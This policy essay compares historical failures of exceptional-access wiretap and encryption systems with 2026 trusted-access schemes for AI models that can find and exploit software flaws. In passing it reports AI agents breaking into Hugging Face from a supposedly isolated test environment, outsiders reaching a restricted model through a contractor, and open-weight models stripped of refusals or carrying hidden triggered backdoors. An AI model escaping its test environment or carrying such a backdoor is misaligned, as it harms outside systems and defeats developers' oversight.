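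The other project is a law against child sexual abuse online, which its opponents call "chat control". The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Governments later preferred to let companies scan messages voluntarily. An interim regulation from July 2026 lets companies do this until 3 April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

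The permanent rules seemed likely to contain the same exemption, because negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a leaked document from late November cast doubt on that. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German bar association that Ireland, which currently chairs the negotiations for the member states, wants to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Companies could then be free to scan on users' devices. The change would not oblige them to, but the 594 scientists also object that the new text leaves the question open.

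The European Parliament wants scanning to be compulsory, but only for suspects and only after a judge has approved it. The talks have stalled over this demand, and Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the governments considered bypassing the Parliament's negotiators. At least nine governments want companies to be able to search everyone's unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. The negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026. If they fail, the interim regulation and its exemption for encrypted messages will stay in force until 2028.

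## What happened where special access was built?

Governments and companies have built several systems that reserve special access for trusted parties, and the history of those that failed is a test of the analysts' predictions. The five cases below involve a wiretapping function, weaker encryption for foreigners, a suspected back door, the records of court-ordered wiretaps, and a tool for breaking into computers.

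### Athens, 2004 to 2005

In most countries, police with a warrant can have a phone company tap a customer's line. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs how somebody used this function to tap the Greek government's phones.

Vodafone Greece routed calls through computers made by the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. They contained software that could copy a conversation and send the copy to the police. Ericsson also sold a management program that staff would use to start each tap. The program kept a list of requests, which an auditor could compare with the taps running to find any that nobody had ordered. Vodafone received the tapping software with an upgrade in January 2003 but had not bought the management program, so its network could tap calls without the usual means of checking who used that ability.

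In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software that operated the tapping function and left no record. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, several activists and a US embassy employee. The network sent copies of the calls to 14 other mobile phones. Calls were encrypted over the air but not inside the company's network. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that encrypting them end to end would also have made legal wiretaps very difficult.

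The taps ran for about seven months. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, which accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson's engineers investigated and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. The company later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitor books that might have helped identify the intruders. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Nobody knows how many conversations the intruders heard, and no court appears to have convicted anyone.

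### Weakened export encryption

In the 1990s, US companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally only a weak version abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. A computer that needed 38,000 years to try all of the Clipper chip's keys could try every 40-bit key in just over a second. The rules let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign traffic while Americans had stronger encryption.

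The two tiers had to work together, so an American website that wanted foreign customers needed a server that could use both strong and weak encryption. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers kept the weak option, and hardly anyone paid attention to it for about 15 years.

In 2015, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam. Each lets an attacker between a browser and a website make them use the old export-grade encryption even though they both support something stronger. The attacker can then break the encryption and read or change the traffic. Scans by University of Michigan researchers found that about 37% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when it became public. The security blog Darknet reports that 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable to Logjam.

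Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that, after a week of preparatory computing, an attacker could use the Logjam attack to break individual connections to most of the vulnerable servers in about a minute each. This was possible because those servers relied on the same 512-bit number.

FREAK also relied on programming mistakes in browsers, and Logjam on a flaw in the protocol that browsers and servers use to agree on encryption, but neither attack could have worked without the weak tier of encryption that the export rules created. There are no known victims, although an eavesdropper would have left few traces. The known consequence was a hurried round of updates to browsers and servers. Americans were as exposed as anyone else, even though the rules had never restricted their own encryption.

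### Juniper, 2012 to 2015

Juniper Networks, an American company, sold firewalls called NetScreen that also encrypted traffic between a customer's offices. In 2008 it added Dual EC, a method for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed Dual EC, and NIST had made it a federal standard. Two Microsoft researchers had warned in 2007 that it might contain a back door.

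Dual EC uses two public values, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve. They are related by a secret number *d*:

*P* = *d* × *Q*.

Anyone who knows *d* can use a small part of the generator's output to predict the rest, including future keys. As far as is known, nobody can calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chooses *Q* can choose it so that they know *d*.

Juniper used its own *Q* and has never explained where it came from, so it is unknown whether anyone held the matching key. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) cites a former intelligence official and three Juniper employees, who said the Defense Department had made Dual EC a condition of some contracts.

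In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's systems and replaced *Q* with a value they had chosen. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues worked this out by comparing dozens of versions of the firewall's software (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*). For more than three years, Juniper's official updates delivered the intruders' *Q* to customers. The numbers generated with it looked as random as before, so no test of the output could have revealed the change.

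Juniper had told customers in 2013 that two safeguards protected them: its own *Q* and a second generator that disguised the output of the first. By then the product no longer used Juniper's *Q*, and the second generator never ran because of a programming error. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the error.

Juniper found the tampering in a code review and announced it in December 2015. It first restored the old *Q* but left Dual EC in place. In 2020 the company told members of Congress that a national government had converted the mechanism the NSA had created, according to a Reuters article in Claims Journal. Bloomberg's sources attribute the tampering to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The Chinese government denies such accusations. The firewall's customers included the US military and large phone companies. No customer had publicly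 reported any damage by 2021, but Juniper had warned them that they could not tell whether anyone had read their traffic.

Intruders who can change a company's source code can also add their own back door, as these intruders did with a master password. Checkoway and colleagues argue that the existing weakness still made the intruders' work easier, because they had to replace only a few constants, whereas building such a mechanism from scratch would have taken extensive changes that reviewers might notice. The password weakens this argument somewhat, since it also went unnoticed for more than two years. But anyone who used the password had to log in and then delete the record, while someone with the right *d* could eavesdrop without logging in.

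### Salt Typhoon, disclosed in 2024

A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires American phone companies to build their networks so they can carry out court-ordered surveillance. In 2024, investigators discovered that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records, read the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court orders.

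The hackers targeted the wiretap systems but did not always get in through them. A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said that at two companies the hackers had explored other parts of the network before they moved to the wiretap systems. The legal requirement therefore did not cause those two break-ins, and the hackers could have stolen call records without it. The wiretap systems added information about whom the US government was watching, which a foreign spy agency could use to protect its own agents.

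By December 2024, the campaign was known to have reached around 80 phone and internet providers in the United States and abroad. Nusca (2025), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe*, reports a later FBI warning that it had reached hundreds of American companies and organisations in more than 80 countries. The campaign began in 2019, about five years before investigators noticed it. The hackers may have reached the wiretap systems later, since Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) mentions a two-year period for the carriers and those systems.

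Reports in 2026 dealt mostly with what the government had known and done. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a study that CISA commissioned and then withheld from the public for four years. The study warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing it at once would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks by setting security standards. That is hard to know, since two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through the old signalling protocol the study criticised, though one said they used it for early reconnaissance.

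DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that the House also investigated China's legal presence in American networks. It found that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

The rules for phone companies are not much stricter than before. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA requires carriers to protect their networks against intruders. The privacy group EPIC (2025) defended the ruling that summer, but the commission withdrew it in November.

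In February 2026 the FBI noticed an intrusion into one of its own networks, which it uses to manage wiretaps. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the intruders came through a supplier of a commercial internet provider. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* reports that the network held personal data on people under investigation and records of who had called whom. The Justice Department did not name a culprit in its notice to Congress. Better security at the phone companies would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because the data was already in the FBI's network.

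### EternalBlue, 2017

EternalBlue was a tool the NSA used to take control of Windows computers remotely. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft did not know about. The agency kept the flaw secret so that the tool would keep working, and did so for more than five years, according to The Washington Post.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The first batch included code that targeted Juniper's firewalls. Juniper Networks (2016) found that an attacker could install it only with physical access to a firewall or administrator privileges. Attackers needed neither to use EternalBlue, which the group published in April 2017.

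Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, criminal software called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking users' files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

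Once EternalBlue leaked, anyone could copy the capability, and the only remedy was to repair every vulnerable computer. The owner of a stolen key, by contrast, can replace it and protect future messages. The NSA had never asked Microsoft to build anything, so this was not exceptional access in the usual sense. It resembles the other cases because only a small, trusted group was supposed to have the capability.

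### Judging from known failures

People study special access mainly when it fails, so these five cases were bound to look bad. They show that such failures happen and can be serious, but not how often they happen.

| Case | Intended user | Who got in | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Police with a warrant | Unknown | About 7 months | An error in the intruders' own update |
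| Export encryption | US intelligence agencies | No known attacker | About 15 years after the rules were relaxed | Academic research |
| Juniper | The NSA, if the suspicion is right | Hackers linked to China, according to Bloomberg | More than 3 years | A review of Juniper's code |
| Salt Typhoon | US police and intelligence agencies | Chinese state hackers | About 5 years from the start of the campaign | An investigation in 2024 |
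| EternalBlue | The NSA | The Shadow Brokers, then anyone | Unknown | The thieves published it |

Many phone networks, however, have had a wiretapping function for decades without a publicly known break-in. CALEA had been in force for 30 years when Salt Typhoon came to light, and no earlier intrusion into an American carrier's wiretap system seems to have become public. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis called major network break-ins of any kind "exceedingly uncommon".

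Good defence also helped T-Mobile during the Salt Typhoon campaign. Its security team searched for suspicious activity for months and found the hackers early enough to avoid a widespread breach. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre and cut the cable to the compromised system.

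How reassuring the quiet decades are depends on how many break-ins anyone would have noticed. If *k* is the number of known break-ins, *T* the total number of years that all the networks have operated, and *q* the share of break-ins that become known, then a rough estimate of the annual rate per network is

rate = *k* / (*q* × *T*).

Suppose a country has ten large carriers, each has had a wiretap system for 30 years, and two break-ins are known among them. That is two known break-ins in 300 carrier-years. If every break-in becomes known, the rate is about 0.7% per carrier per year, and a carrier has a 6% chance of at least one break-in over a decade. If only one in five becomes known, the rate is 3.3% and the chance is 29%.

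The two break-ins are the two companies the FBI official described, but the figure of ten carriers is an assumption. The same campaign hit both companies, so the break-ins are closer to one event than to two independent ones. The public record therefore supports a rough minimum rate but no maximum, because nobody knows *q*.

Three cases suggest that *q* is well below 1. The Athens intruders might have listened for years if their update had worked, because Vodafone's exchanges kept the relevant logs for only five days. Many of the systems that Salt Typhoon entered did not log activity properly. Juniper noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but took them for theft of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg.

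Organisations that discover a break-in often have a motive to keep quiet. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that scapegoating the phone company encourages others to hide incidents. Governments are no more forthcoming. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on Juniper and other incidents, but later said it could not find the report. Secrecy also hides successes. A company that stops an attack on its wiretap system has little reason to announce it, and T-Mobile's story took about two years to come out.

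Even an accurate failure rate would not show how much of the risk comes from special access. Hackers also break into networks without it, and at the American phone companies they took much that had nothing to do with wiretaps. Comparing similar phone companies with and without a wiretapping function would help, but the law requires every American carrier to have one.

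## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with encryption, noting that both consist of algorithms, run on ordinary hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It suggested that governments might therefore control AI much as they had controlled cryptography.

Most later comparisons are about export rules or research, not exceptional access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but academic papers and free software spread the knowledge anyway. They think open-weight models raise the same problem. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who read Amazon's findings about Fable 5, jokes about putting "fix this code"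 on a T-shirt that declares itself a munition, which is how the United States classified strong encryption in the 1990s. The cryptographer Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, fears that new limits on using AI for cryptography research could let the NSA win the next "Crypto War", a name for the disputes over encryption.

Two comparisons come closer to special access. In *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, the commentator Galligan applies the idea of a back door to the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on its use of Claude, a demand Anthropic refused. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, compares Project Glasswing to the US government's process for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying.

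None of these writers checks trusted access against the objections to key escrow one by one, so the comparison below is based on the records of both kinds of system rather than on a published assessment.

### Testing the lessons

| Lesson from exceptional access | Does it hold for AI? | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| A special way in becomes a target | In part | Strangers reached Mythos Preview on the day Glasswing began, but serious attackers have used ordinary accounts |
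| Complexity creates flaws | In part | Anthropic's access settings differ between cloud services, but extra filters make attacks harder |
| Every supplier and partner has to be trustworthy | Yes | The breach through Anthropic's contractor |
| Governments disagree about whom to trust | Yes | The June directive, which cut off allies |
| Controls spread beyond their first purpose | In part | Anthropic's hacking safeguards now cover some mathematics, but other filters have become narrower |
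| Determined adversaries use something else | Yes, after a delay | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Access for one more party is insecure by definition | No | A vetted user of Mythos 5 does not by that fact expose anyone else's data |

Phone companies' wiretap systems contained information that spies could hardly get elsewhere, such as the names of people under surveillance. Mythos Preview attracted intruders too, but they were hobbyists. The spies and extortionists whom Anthropic has caught used ordinary accounts or stolen keys that nobody has linked to an access programme. A master decryption key stays valuable as long as anyone has messages it can decrypt, but a vetted account becomes less attractive as other models catch up, because an attacker gains little by stealing access to something anyone can download.

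The Clipper chip had a flaw in a small check that its designers had added for the police. Trusted access has many similar additions. Anthropic offers its verified tiers through its own apps, three cloud companies and other firms' coding tools, each with its own setup. On one of Amazon's services, approved access applies to all of a customer's workspaces, while on Google's, the customer has to link each project separately and then switch on data sharing for each model and location. A customer who uses both could give the stronger model to more employees than it intended, though no known breach has begun with such a mistake.

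Each extra component that handled keys in a key-recovery system was another place to steal them, whereas an extra filter is another obstacle for the attacker. This is why Anthropic combines several imperfect filters. Complexity is therefore more dangerous in the part of the system that grants exceptions than in the part that blocks requests.

The lesson about suppliers carries over to AI almost unchanged. Strangers reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, just as intruders reached the FBI's wiretap network through a supplier. The developer has to be trustworthy too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that regulators pay attention to how companies release models to the public, which would not have prevented this. Checks on customers would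 not have helped either, because OpenAI was running its own models.

Governments have disagreed about AI access even more openly than about encryption. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to advanced chips and models, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Allies in the middle tier objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, before their main obligations took effect. The June 2026 directive then cut off all foreigners. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Even before that, the US administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, according to Just Security's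 *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare restrictions on AI with those on satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Few countries can respond to AI restrictions by building their own leading models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for them. For the others, an open-weight model is a more realistic way to avoid depending on a foreign government's permission. Restrictions on allies may therefore increase demand for open-weight models, which are the hardest to control.

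### When controls spread

Export controls on hacking tools have affected defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added rules on "intrusion software". According to Moussouris, the wording was broad enough to cover reporting software flaws and responding to break-ins. She served on the US expert group that won exemptions for defensive work after years of renegotiation.

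A new case began on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged, after discoveries by AI companies, that encryption already in use had undisclosed weaknesses. Grubbs reports that by 8 December Anthropic had prohibited using Claude to find new ways to break widely used encryption or to solve the mathematical problems that protect it. The company concedes that the new safeguards may also block harmless work, including the design of new encryption and some number theory. It expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but those sessions will presumably be concentrated in a few small fields.

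The safeguards apply to all customers, including those in the Cyber Verification Program, so cryptographers can no longer get an exception by being vetted. Grubbs suspects that companies such as Google will negotiate exceptions anyway, while start-ups and independent researchers will not. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering security clearances for such sensitive research and privileged access to the resulting discoveries. The agency denies that it wants to slow technological progress and says it works with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

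The new controls cover more subjects than before, but their purpose has hardly changed. Preventing people from breaking encryption is a plausible aim for a hacking safeguard, and Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. Critics of Apple's photo scanning feared something worse, that a government could use software built to find child abuse to search for political images. Anthropic has also loosened its biology filter and its limits on searching source code, so within months AI controls have expanded in some areas and been relaxed in others.

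### How quickly adversaries find a substitute

Powerful AI capabilities can be withheld for a time because training a comparable model takes enormous computing power. A criminal who wanted the abilities of Mythos 5 in June had to wait until November for an open-weight model that matched it in AISI's simulated attacks. Encryption was harder to withhold in the 1990s because a competent programmer could write the software alone, and anyone who distrusted the Clipper chip could buy other encryption the same day.

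But the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do not expect the delay to last. In a joint warning described by CyberScoop, they said that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year despite companies' restrictions. The R Street Institute argues that access tiers already fail to keep capable models from attackers, while preventing defenders who were not selected from using the best models to scan their code. Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the claim about attackers, but the claim about defenders has become weaker since October, when individual security professionals could begin to apply for Mythos models.

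### Testing the differences

Cryptographers' most basic objection to back doors does not carry over to AI. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) calls it a tautology that your system is insecure if someone else gets access to your messages, because that person may be less trustworthy than you. The Conversation (2025) also presents the problem with back doors as a matter of "math and physics, not politics". This objection works for encryption because the purpose of encryption is to keep everyone else out, but an AI model has no such purpose. If a bank uses Mythos 5 to check its own software, people who use Fable 5 lose nothing. Whether trusted access is safe depends on how people behave and how well the controls work, so nobody can settle it by definition.

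A company can also monitor, repair and withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as soon as the June directive arrived, and brought Fable 5 back 19 days later with a new classifier. By contrast, Juniper's official updates delivered the intruders' changes for more than three years before anyone noticed.

Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop partway through tasks. More than 40 people, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, soon signed a letter calling for the restrictions to end. They argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Watching is also less reliable than repairing. The strangers who reached Mythos Preview used it for two weeks, and Anthropic cannot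 search the past conversations of customers with no data retention because it doesn't store them.

The damage from a stolen account is also easier to limit than the damage from a stolen master key. Anyone who copied the complete Clipper key collection could have decrypted calls from every Clipper phone, including old recordings, without leaving a trace on the victims' phones. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) identifies "large-scale, hard-to-detect abuse" as a recurring worry in disputes over encryption. Someone who steals a vetted AI account can see that user's work but not other customers' conversations, and can use the model only until the company closes the account.

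But the main danger of a stolen AI account is that the thief can ask the model to find and exploit flaws, not that the thief can read conversations. One unknown flaw in a common program can endanger millions of people who have never used the model. Monitoring creates another risk, because anyone who stole all the conversations that Anthropic stores from vetted users could learn of unrepaired flaws at many organisations at once. Anthropic's plan to let customers keep this data in their own cloud storage would divide the collection into smaller targets.

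### Withheld protection

Exceptional access takes away protection that ordinary users could otherwise have, namely encryption that nobody else can break, whereas trusted access takes nothing away from them and only withholds an additional ability. This difference matters most while attackers also lack that ability. Once attackers have it, a defender without it is worse off than before, even if the defender's own tools are unchanged.

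Moussouris argues that the ability and the protection can't be separated in practice. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and a model that is worse at helping attackers do these things will also be worse at helping defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much routine security work, such as reviewing code and sorting alerts, doesn't need the strongest model. But they call an older model "a floor, not parity" for a country whose enemies have something better.

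The export rules of the 1990s are a closer precedent for restricting AI to trusted users than key escrow is, because they allowed Americans strong encryption and foreigners only a weaker version. The rules eventually endangered Americans too, because American servers supported both versions. AI users are similarly connected. A bank may have Mythos 5, but it also runs free software written by volunteers who may not have it. Anthropic recognised this at the start of Glasswing, when it included open-source security organisations and donated $4 million in addition to usage credits. That helps, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that the volunteers lack time more than access.

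### The value of partial success

Imperfect filters and identity checks can still make some attacks take more money or effort than they are worth. Supporters of exceptional access could say the same of their proposals, since many criminals are careless and would not switch to another service. Levy and Robinson made roughly that argument for their design in 2018.

In one respect, partial success is easier to defend for AI filters than for exceptional access. An app with exceptional access exposes its honest users to the risk that someone will abuse that access, even if criminals avoid the app. When an attacker gets past an AI filter, honest users are usually no worse off than they would be without it, apart from false refusals.

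Making each use of access more burdensome can also restrain the trusted party. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* proposes designing exceptional access so that each use places a heavy burden on society, which would make mass surveillance impractical. AI companies do something similar when they limit the number of users in an approved organisation or require approval for each penetration test. But they can change these limits much more easily, because the limits are company rules rather than part of a mathematical design.

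### When the weights get out

Released or stolen model weights are the closest AI equivalent of a leaked master key. People can copy either one without limit, use it where nobody is watching, and ignore the rules that bound the original holder. The AI company can't close a user's account or fix the copies.

Safeguards trained into the model offer little protection at that point. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, Schneier (2026) passes on a warning that people now routinely publish versions of most popular open-weight models with the refusals removed. Such a version can also contain a back door that stays inactive until a chosen word or date triggers it. A defender who switches to one of these versions because a commercial model keeps refusing may add a new vulnerability to their own systems.

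A model is harder to steal and use than an encryption key. A Clipper key was 80 bits long and would fit on a slip of paper. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its file would be 2.8 terabytes, and running it requires expensive specialised computers. These obstacles can slow a thief and may make the theft easier to notice, but they are minor for a state or a well-funded company. If a model's weights are released openly, anyone can download them, so there is no theft to detect, and people can rent the computers needed to run it.

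The remedies for leaked model weights and a leaked encryption key also differ. An owner can replace a key, but releasing a new model does not disable copies of the old one. In that respect, leaked weights are more like EternalBlue, the NSA hacking tool. Repairing vulnerable software reduces the value of a leaked model over time, whereas a new key can't protect messages that a thief has already recorded.

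### Does the analogy condemn trusted access?

The case that the lesson of exceptional access carries over to AI starts with what happened in 2026. Anthropic's most restricted model leaked to outsiders on the first day. Within about two months, the US government was deciding who could use its successor, and allies learned that they could lose access overnight. By November anyone could download a comparable model, while many defenders had gone most of that time without one. Exceptional access follows the same pattern, in which a control burdens honest people and determined adversaries find a substitute.

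The arrangement also gives a few institutions a great deal of power. Fortune (2026) observed in April that Anthropic was effectively deciding who could have one of the most advanced hacking capabilities ever developed. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that keeping models away from bad actors may divert money from repairs and better infrastructure. Government involvement does not remove the conflict of interest, because the NSA, which now helps decide which models fall under the voluntary US release scheme, also benefits from unrepaired flaws. It benefited from the flaw behind EternalBlue for more than five years.

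The best reply is that trusted access for computer security does not have to work for long. A wiretap function has to stay open to police and secure against everyone else for decades, because police will always want to use it. Glasswing's members use their access to fix vulnerabilities, and each fix reduces the harm attackers can do when they get a similar model. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* accepts that the capabilities will spread and recommends using early access to repair widely used software that the government depends on.

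The time a secret has to last makes an enormous difference. Suppose a system has a constant 30% chance per year of a serious breach. The chance of at least one breach in *t* years is

1 − 0.7<sup>*t*</sup>.

If a control had a 30% chance of being breached each year, the chance of a breach would be about 14% over five months and more than 99.9% over 20 years. A control too weak for a permanent wiretap system could therefore still be good enough for a short head start. The 30% is only an illustration, and the first Glasswing breach took less than a day, though it did little harm.

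This reply depends on defenders using the time. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, told ChinaTalk that the government's process for disclosing flaws works well only when the manufacturer repairs them urgently. Maintainers of open-source software had patched about one in eight reported flaws after seven months, so by that measure the head start was far too short for them. It was long enough to be useful for organisations such as Mozilla, which can repair and update their own products. In their case, the history of exceptional access is a weak argument against a temporary restriction, but a much stronger one against a restriction with no planned end.

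Early access is harder to justify for biology than for hacking. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that early access suits hacking unusually well because a model that finds flaws can help repair them almost as readily as exploit them, and that other risks may need a different response. A software update can't protect people from a new pathogen, and vaccines take time to develop, test and produce. A company that withholds dangerous biological capabilities may therefore have to keep them secret for many years, and special-access systems have the worst record over such long periods.
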